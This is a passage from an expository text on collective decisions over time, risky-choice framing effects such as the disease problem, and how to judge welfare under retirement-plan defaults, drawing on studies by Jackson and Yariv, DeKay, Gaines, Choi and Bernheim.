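Pitis derives the same rule for artificial agents that serve several people, such as a household robot working for a couple, and shows that the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each person. But Pitis objects that the first date then controls every later one, and suggests two compromises. The agent can return to the original weights every so often, which causes a reversal each time, or it can move the weights part of the way back at every step, which Pitis calls historical discounting. In a version of the work and play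 example where the person gradually comes to value occasional play, strict consistency is worth 3.2 by the standards of the first day, a very slow return to current preferences is worth 3.198, and always following current preferences is worth 2.635. The slow return still lets the person's later preferences eventually take over.

### Overruling an agreement, or dividing the money

A planner who wants to be consistent and time-invariant without following one twin can instead weaken the unanimity requirement. The planner could use a discount factor of 0.7 and respect the twins' agreement only when everyone with a factor between 0.5 and 0.9 would also agree. The twins' agreement to gain 48 now and 100 in two years would then no longer count.

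There is some precedent for ignoring agreements of this kind. Carla and Dev, the politicians who both favoured a reform because they disagreed about the future of trade, also agreed for incompatible reasons. Jackson and Yariv point out that the two cases are formally similar, with years in place of possible outcomes and discount factors in place of probabilities. But the case for overruling the twins is weaker, because Ada and Bertha can both be right about how much they care about next year, while Carla and Dev could not both be right about trade. A planner who refuses the change denies each twin what she counts as a gain of 3, and cannot justify the refusal by saying that one of them is mistaken.

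The twins could also stop sharing one stream. If each has her own money, Bertha can lend Ada 10 this year in return for 14 next year. Assuming each unit of money is worth the same to them, the repayment is worth 7 today to Ada and 12.6 to Bertha, so Ada gains 3 and Bertha gains 2.6. Each twin then follows her own plan, so the planner has nothing to reconsider.

However, this works only if the planner accepts the result. Next year Ada will be 14 poorer and Bertha 14 richer, and a planner who wanted to treat them equally from then on might cancel the debt. If Bertha expected that, she would not lend. Jackson and Yariv cite Stéphane Zuber's result that, even when everyone has a separate stream, a planner can combine their preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if they all have the same discount factor. Private property therefore avoids the planner's inconsistency by leaving later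 decisions to the owners, but it cannot help with a roof, a park or anything else that people have to share.

### Groups that settled on patience

A later experiment by Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, brought 60 people in Rennes to three sessions four weeks apart, where they decided both alone and in fixed groups of five. Individuals stated what earlier payment they would value as much as €100 four or eight weeks later. Groups did the same for €500, which their members would share equally. Each group held four straw polls and then a final vote, and the median answer became the group's decision. Some questions about the same two dates came up again in a later session, so the experiment could test whether people kept to their earlier answers, as Millner and Heal think a test of time consistency should.

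Ten of the 12 groups were patient, compared with 30 per cent of individuals. Being patient meant usually refusing to take any less money to be paid earlier. Individuals' answers were significantly inconsistent between sessions, although the average shifts were only 2 or 3 per cent and went in opposite directions. The groups' answers showed no significant inconsistency.

Most of the groups reached consistency by converging on the most patient answer available, rather than by averaging their members' preferences. Of the members who were patient when choosing alone, 78 per cent got their way in more than four of the six decisions, and none of the impatient members did. This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, since a group that ranks everything as its patient members do can be perfectly consistent.

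Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a utilitarian planner that combined the members' individual answers, and found that the planner would have been inconsistent. They present this as a replication of Jackson and Yariv's result. But the individuals were already inconsistent to about the same degree, so the planner's inconsistency may only reflect theirs.

The groups' task was also easier than the one in the theorem. Each decision compared two single payments, and Jackson and Yariv note that a compromise discount factor can satisfy unanimity in that case. The groups never chose between streams like the sisters' three plans, where the circles arise. Joint decisions also aren't always consistent. In earlier studies that Denant-Boemont and colleagues review, couples were more patient together than apart, but their joint choices still violated stationarity.

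## The disease problem: the same outcomes in two descriptions

The planner who served Ada and Bertha knew exactly what each repair was worth to them. A planner who has to ask people what they want must first describe the options, and the description can change the answer. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told participants that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Participants then chose between two programmes. One group read these descriptions, slightly shortened here:

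- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-in-three chance that none will.

The other group read these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. About 70 per cent of the first group chose A, but only about 20 per cent of the second group chose C.

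Neither choice is wrong by itself. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who takes the certain one dislikes risk. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, calls this "a taste, not an error". But participants were randomly assigned to one version. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have taken the certain programme in one wording and the gamble in the other.

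### The prediction from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, predicted this switch. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everybody lives, so every death is a loss. Each further life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before.

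Tversky and Kahneman later put numbers on this idea. As Kühberger (2023) explains in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, their 1992 value function gives a gain of x a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x a value of −2.25x^0.88. If we apply it to lives and weight each outcome by its stated probability, the programmes come out as follows:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Better option |
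|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Certain programme |
| "Die" | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −417.7 | Gamble |

The switch comes entirely from the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the two programmes would tie in both wordings. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It doesn't contribute to the switch because it multiplies both values in the second row.

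The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which understate moderate and large probabilities. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths therefore counts for less than two thirds, so the gamble looks even better in the second wording.

Kühberger points out that the theory has no account of error. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will choose A over B and D over C, but a sizeable minority in each group did the opposite. The 1992 version also predicts that the pattern will reverse when probabilities are small, but a 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and others found no such reversal.

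### Replications before and during the pandemic

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. They replaced the United States with the participants' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease. The effect appeared again but was smaller. According to Gaines, the 99 per cent confidence interval ran from 53 to 67 per cent of the original size.

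Other large datasets show similar results. In the 1999 meta-analysis, which covered more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63 per cent of participants chose the certain option when the wording described gains and 41 per cent when it described losses. Kühberger also reports a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the effect was about as large as the one Klein and colleagues found.

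Gaines wondered whether people would still switch when the problem was real to them. In September and October 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and respondents had to choose between two ways of relaxing the rules more slowly. One would certainly save 200 of the 600, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. Some respondents read about lives saved, some about deaths and some about both.

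The certain option was only about 5 points more popular in the "saved" wording than in the "die" wording, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaines treats this as evidence that the wording had no effect, but his data were only about three times as likely under no effect as under some effect. His estimate is uncertain by roughly 8 points in either direction, so it is compatible with a modest effect of 10 points, but hardly with the 22-point effect in the meta-analysis.

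The realism of the problem probably does not explain this result. Among the 134 respondents who said that a relative, friend or colleague had died of COVID, 66 per cent chose the certain option in the "saved" wording and 46 per cent in the "die" wording. Among those who knew nobody who had died, the figures were 54 and 48 per cent. People who were losing sleep over the pandemic also responded more to the wording than people who weren't. These groups were too small for firm conclusions, but if taking the problem seriously made people less sensitive to the wording, the bereaved and those losing sleep should have responded to it less than the others.

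Gaines compares his estimate with 11 others from 2020, taken from six articles. None was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the one in the 36-sample replication. Asking about COVID rather than an unnamed disease made little difference. His own result is the unusual one, and his wording may have contributed to it. By writing "200 of those 600 people", he accidentally made it easier to see what would happen to the other 400. However, his results differed most from the original in the "die" wording, which did not contain that phrase.

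### Half of the outcome is missing

In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the description of Programme A covers 200 people, and the reader has to infer what happens to the other 400. The description of Programme C covers just those 400. Only the gambles have complete descriptions. The two groups therefore read about different parts of the same outcome, as well as reading different wording.

Kühberger and Tanner (2010) gave 558 people similar problems about the environment, and in some versions left out part of the gamble's description. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*. With the usual descriptions, 30 per cent of participants chose the gamble in the gain wording and 61 per cent in the loss wording. When the description left out the chance that none would be saved (gain wording) or that none would die (loss wording),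 the figures were 52 and 48 per cent. When it mentioned only that chance, they were 23 and 78 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,119 people in China.

Prospect theory cannot explain why the effect disappeared in the second case. In that theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so leaving it out should change nothing. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, people reduce the options to their gist. Programme A becomes "some people will be saved" and B becomes "some or none will be saved", which makes A look better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, "some or none will die" looks better than "some will die". Without the "none" outcome in the gamble, both options have the same gist and people have no reason to favour either.

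*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 18 pairs of descriptions on 906 people online and 521 students. Some pairs gave only the good part of an option, some only the bad part and some both. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how many chose the gamble, with the descriptions converted to the numbers of the 600-person problem.

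| Descriptions | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| The usual ones | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "200 saved" or "2/3 chance none saved"; "400 die" or "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| "400 not saved" or "1/3 chance 600 saved"; "200 do not die" or "2/3 chance 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% |

In the third row, the gain wording mentions the good part of the certain option and the bad part of the gamble, and the loss wording does the reverse. The effect grows to 71 points. The fourth row swaps which parts each wording mentions, and people now gamble more often under the gain wording. Someone who chooses which parts to mention can therefore push the public towards either option without writing anything false.

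Full descriptions reduced the effect from about 24 points to 10, so the information missing from the partial descriptions accounts for more than half of it. Earlier researchers had usually found no effect with full descriptions, but DeKay notes that they typically tested fewer than 100 people this way and could easily have missed a smaller one.

DeKay suggests that the rest of the effect arises because "400 people will not be saved" seems less bad than "no people will be saved". A model that includes this difference accounted for the remaining effect. He had not planned the model before collecting the data, but it also did better than the explicated valence and fuzzy-trace models on DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples.

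### "At least 200"

A reader may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Suppose someone guesses that 30 of the others will survive too. Programme A then saves 230 people, against an average of 200 for the gamble. If the same person reads "400 people will die" as at least 400 and guesses 430, Programme C is worse than the gamble, in which 400 die on average. Choosing A in one version and D in the other is consistent, because this reader believes that A and C would save different numbers of people. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that this reading explains the effect.

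In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt Mandel's account. People also switch when they choose between gambles for money, and hardly anyone would read a sure win of a stated sum as a win of "at least" that sum. DeKay's full descriptions are a further problem for the account. They state that 200 of the 600 people will be saved and 400 will not, which rules out reading "200" as "at least 200", yet a 10-point effect remained.

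### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two descriptions can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still give a listener different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie showed this in 2006 with two plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. They asked participants to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Calling a cup half empty therefore gives a clue about how full it used to be.

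A description can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Earlier participants gave a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe such a team, and these people were more likely to mention the successes when the team was impressive. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes" may be responding to an implied recommendation.

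McKenzie and colleagues also describe an experiment on whether such inferences cause framing effects. People rated a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". Other participants read one of these descriptions and guessed how many shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed lower. A third group saw the player's full record, with both made and missed shots, along with one of these guesses. They rated him more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made", though they had never seen a one-sided description themselves.

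The shopper who refused mince when its label gave the fat content may have reasoned the same way. A butcher is more likely to mention fat when the meat has more of it than usual. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, just over half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said that 80 per cent of patients were cured or that 20 per cent remained sick.

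This explanation works less well for the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Each version of the problem uses the same word for both programmes, either "saved" or "die". The word "saved" might suggest that the writer is optimistic about the programmes, but that is no reason to prefer the certain one. To support the explanation, researchers would have to show that speakers tend to use "saved" when the certain option is better, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no study showing this.

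### Can it be rational to switch?

McKenzie and colleagues have another defence that does cover the disease problem. If someone has a preference gap between a certain 200 survivors and a one-third chance of 600, neither choice is wrong for them. They may take the certain programme one day and the gamble the next, and the wording may determine which they choose. The usual argument against them assumes that their preferences are complete. On that assumption, one programme must be better by their own standards, and they must have chosen the worse one at least once.

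The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are a sign of good reasoning. In his example from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon can see the killing of his daughter Iphigenia as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. He knows that these are the same act, but each description brings out a different reason for or against it. Bermúdez thinks a rational person facing a conflict of values should be able to move between such descriptions and compare them. If the conflict remains unresolved, they may reasonably judge the act differently under each description.

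Kühberger replies that this is much harder to defend when the descriptions are equivalent. Obedience and murder are different moral considerations, whereas a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of failure are the same consideration stated in two ways. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, note that he applies his argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple cases like the disease problem.

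The problem may still involve a conflict of values between making sure that some people live and giving everyone a chance. But someone who has noticed both aims can keep both in mind whichever word they read. A preference gap makes the switch excusable because it permits either choice, but it doesn't explain why "saved" should push so many people the same way. To explain that, we still need something like prospect theory or the missing halves of the descriptions.

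Kahneman and Tversky thought the people who switched answers between the two versions would agree that the versions should be treated alike. In 1984 they wrote that participants who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had switched in 1993, between 47 and 69 per cent said the versions should be treated alike.

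In a more recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants answered both versions of a slightly altered disease problem. The certain programme was chosen by 71 per cent in the "saved" wording and 55 per cent in the "die" wording, and about 20 per cent of participants switched. Those who switched tended to rate switching as reasonable, averaging 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants' ratings hardly changed after they read one argument that only the outcomes matter and another that a problem can have several reasonable perspectives. The results cover only the 53 per cent who passed a test of whether they had understood the arguments, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, by contrast, people often corrected their choices after seeing that they had broken a rule. The disease problem results therefore give a planner less reason to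 assume that people want protection from the effects of wording.

### One public, two policies

Suppose a health authority surveys the public about the two programmes and adopts the more popular one. If responses split as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's study, it would choose the certain programme when the survey described outcomes as lives saved and the gamble when it described them as deaths. The averages in the 1999 meta-analysis produce the same reversal. Even if every citizen who switches is excusable, the authority must pick one programme for everyone, and whoever drafts the questionnaire in effect makes that choice.

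Whether a framing effect changes the policy that a majority prefers depends on how closely opinion is divided, as well as on the size of the effect. In DeKay's experiment, support for the certain option differed by about 24 points between the usual wordings, but a majority preferred it in both (76 per cent and 52.5 per cent). Among Gaines's respondents who knew nobody who had died of COVID, a difference of 6 points turned a majority of 54 per cent into a minority of 48 per cent. An authority therefore cannot ignore a small framing effect when opinion is closely divided.

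An authority might instead use the survey to estimate how much risk the public will accept and apply that estimate to other decisions, which would spread the effect of the wording much further. Under the value function above, a person who reads about lives saved will choose a programme with a certain outcome over the gamble if it saves at least 173 people, while a person who reads about deaths will require at least 222. The authority would therefore adopt cautious policies on vaccines, hospitals and floods if its survey described lives saved, and riskier ones if it described deaths. However, *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* points out that sure things and all-or-nothing risks seem rare in real life, though most of the research uses them.

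Officials may be no less susceptible to framing than the public. Gaines repeats a story Kahneman told in 2011 about Tversky giving the problem to public-health officials. Their answers changed with the wording, and when he showed them the inconsistency, they responded with "embarrassed silence". The story suggests that professional experience did not protect this group from the effect. But it includes no numbers and no elected politicians, so we cannot use it to estimate how often officials switch or whether politicians switch more.

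### Showing both descriptions

An obvious remedy is to give people both descriptions at once. James Druckman tried this in 2001, describing the programme with the guaranteed outcome as one under which "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". People split about evenly between the two programmes, without the usual tilt towards one of them. Kühberger notes that we cannot tell whether the added word or the added number made the difference. DeKay's experiment added the missing numbers but kept "saved" in one version and "die" in the other, and the two groups' choices moved closer together but still differed.

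In Gaines's survey, respondents who read about both deaths and lives saved chose the certain option more often than those who read about either alone. If the single descriptions had shifted people in opposite directions from a settled view, the combined description should have produced a result between the other two. It seems instead to have acted as a third frame, so it may not reveal what people thought before the question was framed. It is still easier to defend than the other two, because it leaves nothing out and nobody has to choose which outcome to mention.

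Exposure to opposing arguments may have less effect than one might hope. In 2020, people could hardly avoid debate about how many lives restrictions would save and what they would cost. Gaines observes that participants in that debate spoke of saving and losing lives more or less haphazardly, yet most of the experiments from that year still found a strong framing effect. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in those studies heard arguments for each programme just before choosing. McKenzie and colleagues did present opposing arguments just before asking people for their views, but those arguments were about whether it is reasonable to switch, and they had almost no influence.

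Extra thinking time seems to reduce framing effects a little. Kühberger reports smaller effects in studies that made people deliberate and larger ones in studies that put them under time pressure, although skill with numbers made little difference. Relevant knowledge can also help when the wording influences people by suggesting a comparison. In the basketball research, experts, who presumably knew how often a typical player scores, showed a much weaker effect, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical treatment's results. A doctor who quotes a survival rate could therefore add the rate for the standard treatment, so that patients don't have to guess it from the wording.

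The authority can also ask the same people both versions and see who switches. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, about four in five participants gave the same answer twice, and those consistent answers are a sounder basis for policy than either survey alone. The authority could then vary the number of lives the certain programme saves. For someone with the value function above, the wording matters only if that number is between about 172 and 222. This person would prefer the certain programme under either wording if it saved 230 people, and the gamble under either wording if it saved 150. Within the range, the authority cannot attribute to this person a preference that is independent of its own wording.

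## Retirement-plan defaults and rules for judging welfare

A health authority can show people both descriptions of a programme, but an employer with a pension plan has to pick one frame, because the plan needs a rule for employees who never return the form. The employer can leave them out until they sign up, or enrol them until they opt out. Either way, employees may contribute, change the amount or stop, so the two arrangements differ only in the default.

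Governments increasingly decide for employers whether workers are enrolled automatically. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) lists Britain, Italy and New Zealand among the countries with nationwide automatic enrolment. In the United States, the main workplace retirement account is the 401(k), which takes a percentage of the employee's pay and often adds a matching contribution from the employer. Since 2025, the SECURE 2.0 Act has required most 401(k) plans created after December 2022 to enrol employees automatically and to raise their contributions over time unless they opt out.

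### What automatic enrolment does to saving

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) examines a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan at 3 per cent of pay. Of the employees who joined under the new rule, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those who joined the year before. Madrian and Shea add that the vast majority kept the default contribution rate and investments, a combination that very few employees had chosen under the old rule (quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck*, 2011).

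A default can therefore hold some people's saving down while raising other people's. Suppose 50 of 100 employees would sign up unprompted and contribute 6 per cent of their pay, an average of 3 per cent across all 100. If the company instead enrols everyone at 3 per cent, and 86 stay at that rate while the other 14 opt out, the average falls to about 2.6 per cent. Madrian and Shea reported simulations in an earlier version of their paper in which automatic enrolment reduced total saving after only a few years.

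Choi and colleagues tested the long-run effect at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. They calculated the balance each employee would have left after withdrawals, assuming investment returns of 5 per cent a year, and converted it into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance. This let them compare people who stayed six months with people who stayed five years.

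Automatic enrolment alone raised the average rate by 0.6 percentage points of pay. Escalation, in which contributions rise each year unless the employee objects, added 0.2 points at firms that already had automatic enrolment. Firms that introduced both at once gained 0.8 points. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6 points, whereas a simple projection from employees' first year, with 85 per cent of them accepting escalation, gives 2.6 points.

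Several things account for the difference:

- Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up with those whom the firm had enrolled.
- In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29 per cent the third.
- Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep the employer's matching contributions.
- Employees who left took 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash.

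Nine firms make a small sample, and the estimates assume that people who leave repeat the same behaviour at a new employer with the same plan. But larger datasets show similar leakage. In records covering more than two million participants, 40 per cent of departing workers cashed out their whole balance. Escalation may have a larger effect elsewhere, since about 60 per cent of employees accept it in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But when Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's acceptance rates, the gain from introducing both policies rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 points.

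These results show how much people save but not whether they are better off. Employees who caught up unprompted presumably wanted to save and were slow to start. Those who cashed out may never have wanted to save, or may have given in to present bias when the money became available. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias explains both why automatic policies raise saving at first and why people later spend the money.

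### Why people's choices cannot pick the default

Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees enrol in its retirement plan when they have to opt in, and 90 stay enrolled when they have to opt out. A planner who relies on these choices will conclude from the opt-in result that 60 per cent would rather not join, but from the opt-out result that 90 per cent want to. Most employees will therefore appear to approve of whichever default the company adopts.

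In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices are likely to diverge from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices between present and future. A pension default involves at least four of them.

The planner could try to model why people stay with the default, and use the model to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call this approach behavioural revealed preference. It requires the planner to know a good deal about how preferences lead to choices, and different accounts can fit the same behaviour. In the main version of Taha Choukhmane's 2024 model, people act as if each change to their contributions cost them $250. Goldin and Reck point out that the best default depends on whether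 such "as if" costs are real.

Suppose an employee on a 3 per cent default would gain $200 by moving to 6 per cent, but doesn't move. If the form really costs her $250 in time and worry, she is right to stay. If it takes ten minutes, at a cost of $10, and she never gets round to it, she loses $190 by staying. Suppose the company instead picks a default so bad that leaving it is worth $300 to her, so she fills in the form and chooses 6 per cent. Compared with the 3 per cent default, this leaves her $50 worse off if the form really costs her $250, but $190 better off if it costs her $10. The company should spare her the form in the first case and push her to fill it in in the second, but it can't tell from her behaviour which case it faces.

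Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that this difficulty is general. In his example, someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid guilt, but would be happier if somebody else imposed a split that gave the partner less. A planner cannot discover this by offering to impose the unequal split, because the person would feel guilty about accepting.

### The Bernheim and Rangel criterion

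The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without first explaining why people's choices change with the frame. The planner first discards choices that are clearly mistakes and treats the remaining frames as admissible. One option is better for a person than another if, under every admissible frame, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each of them when both are available, the planner leaves the pair unranked. When someone's choices don't depend on the frame, the method gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

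Suppose an employee called Farah can contribute 0, 3 or 6 per cent of her pay, and a planner knows what she would do in each of the following situations.

| Rates on offer | Lowest rate is the default | Highest rate is the default | Lowest rate is the default, and the leaflet wrongly denies that the employer matches contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 or 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
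| 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If all three frames are admissible, the planner can't rank any of the rates, because Farah sometimes picks one and sometimes the other from every pair. But in the last column she has a false belief about what her contributions would earn. Once the planner discards that column, Farah never chooses 0 when 3 is available, so 3 per cent is better for her than nothing. The planner still can't rank 6 per cent against either of the other rates.

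The planner needs the rows with two options because, if Farah only ever chose from all three rates, any two rates she never picked would each count as better than the other.

Discarding a second column would complete the ranking, but the result depends on which one the planner discards. If the planner decides that Farah is merely being passive when the lowest rate is the default, the middle column remains, and 6 is best, then 3, then 0. If the planner decides that she is merely being passive when the highest rate is the default, the first column remains, and 3 is best, then 0, then 6. The planner therefore needs a reason, independent of the resulting ranking, for discarding a frame.

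In 2016, Bernheim proposed a definition of a mistake that counts a choice as one only if it rests on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to. He warned that economists often argue in a circle when they identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, but it holds pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Under his definition, a planner may correct her belief about the boxes but has no grounds for overruling her taste in fruit.

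The leaflet is a clear case of such a misunderstanding, but inertia is harder to classify. An employee who considers the form and decides it isn't worth the bother has misunderstood nothing. An employee who expects every month to fill it in the following month is wrong about her own future behaviour, and a planner could reasonably disregard her inaction. Both leave the form blank, so the planner would have to ask them what they expected to do.

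Even when a planner can't rank two options, the person's choices can still limit how much each could be worth to them. If the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, Bernheim would conclude that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. A planner could bound the value of a pension contribution in the same way, by asking how much extra pay an employee would need to give it up under each default.

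### Learning from employees who ignore the default

In practice, an employer sees one group of employees who must opt in to the plan and another who must opt out, but never the same person under every frame. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a planner can learn from such data by focusing on people who would choose the same way under either frame.

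In the company with 100 employees, 40 enrol when they have to opt in, so they would enrol under either default. Ten leave when they have to opt out, so they would not enrol under either default. The other 50 follow the default. Of the 50 employees whose choices are consistent, 40, or 80 per cent, favour enrolling.

That calculation already relies on several assumptions. The two groups of employees must be alike, as they would be if the company assigned the default at random. The default must not change what employees want, and those who choose the same way under both defaults must really prefer what they choose. There must also be no employees who would go against both defaults, enrolling when they have to opt in but leaving when they have to opt out.

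The last of these assumptions matters least here. If five employees were contrary in this way, 35 would always enrol and five never would, so 87.5 per cent of the consistent employees would favour enrolling. At most ten employees can be contrary, and if ten were, nobody would always refuse and the share would be 100 per cent. So even without the assumption, the planner knows that the share is at least 80 per cent.

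Applying the 80 per cent figure to the 50 followers requires a much stronger assumption, that people who follow the default are as likely to favour enrolling as people who ignore it. Without that assumption, the share of all employees who favour enrolling could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the followers do, to 90 per cent, if all do.

The default also mainly affects the followers. The 40 who always enrol and the ten who never do get the same outcome under either rule, apart from having to fill in a form. The 80 per cent figure is therefore based only on people whom the default hardly affects. If every employee has the same amount at stake, automatic enrolment is the better default only when more than half of the followers want to enrol.

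There is some reason to expect them to be less keen than the others. Choi and colleagues note that automatic policies raise contributions most among people with weak motives for saving. A planner can allow for part of this by doing the calculation separately for different kinds of employee. Suppose the company's records show a difference by pay:

| | Enrol when opting in | Stay when opting out | Follow the default | Share of consistent employees who favour enrolling |
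|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lower-paid employees | 10 | 42 | 32 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| 50 higher-paid employees | 30 | 48 | 18 | 30 of 32 (94%) |

If followers resemble consistent employees with similar pay, about 35 of the 50 followers (69 per cent) want to enrol. This is lower than 80 per cent because most followers are in the pay group that is less interested in enrolling. The planner still has to assume that followers are typical of their pay group.

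Better evidence would come from something that makes people pay attention without changing what they want. Suppose that after a reminder, 50 of the 100 employees enrol when they have to opt in and 80 stay when they have to opt out. Now 50 always enrol, 20 never do and 30 follow the default. The reminder has moved 20 of the original 50 followers into the other two groups, ten into each. If the remaining 30 are also split equally in what they want, 65 of the 100 employees want to enrol, but the original 50 followers, who are the people the default affects, are evenly divided.

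The answer may also depend on when the planner counts workers' choices. Choukhmane found that, among workers who stayed at their firms, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year, because employees who had to opt in chose higher rates later on. Someone who takes two years to sign up looks like a follower of the default in the first year but a committed saver by the third. Their later choice is some evidence that they would have welcomed automatic enrolment, though people who leave a firm early never provide such evidence.

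If the followers were evenly split, the planner would have to compare what each side could lose. An employee who wanted to join but didn't loses employer contributions that she can't claim later. One who was enrolled but didn't want to be can withdraw his money when he leaves his job, but he pays income tax on it and, if he is under 59½, usually a 10 per cent penalty. Until then he may have to borrow. Choi and colleagues cite a large study which found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20 per cent of the pension saving that automatic enrolment created, although the people it enrolled became less likely to fall into financial distress.

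Each follower would choose enrolment under one default and refuse it under the other. Unless the planner can discard one of those choices as a mistake, the Bernheim and Rangel criterion leaves the two options unranked for all 50 followers. The planner could then compare the defaults only by the trouble they cause. Under an opt-in default, 40 people must fill in a form, compared with ten under an opt-out default. This favours automatic enrolment but doesn't establish whether the followers should be saving.

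### What people would choose without error

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a planner can often judge what is best for people. In *Nudge* (2008), they proposed steering people towards what is best for them "as judged by themselves", without removing any options. They mean the judgement people make after reflection, with good information and enough self-control. If employees say on reflection that they want to save, and only inertia stops them, automatic enrolment gives them what they want.

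Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calls this "means paternalism" and compares it to a satellite navigation device, which leaves the driver to choose the destination. He argues that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are well informed and reasonably free of bias. Automatic enrolment passes this test if most people would prefer to be in the plan. Choices made under a default can't establish whether they would, so a planner needs other evidence, such as the choices of the consistent employees or people's considered statements.

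Sunstein would also let regulators overrule an informed choice if it makes a person's life go badly enough. He doubts that Bernheim's distinction between mistaken beliefs and sound tastes is very useful, because people choose few things as ends in themselves. Even Norma presumably wants apples for the pleasure of eating them, and she could be wrong about how much pleasure they will give. A 25-year-old deciding how much money to have at 70 could likewise be wrong about how much the money will improve her life.

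Some economists go further and estimate the error-free preferences. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) describes a method that fits prospect theory to people's choices between gambles and then removes loss aversion and probability distortion. The remaining utility function is supposed to represent what each person would want without bias.

### Whether there is an inner chooser

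Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject preference purification in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that the planner tries to work out what this agent would want without the shell. They see no reason in psychology to believe that such an agent exists.

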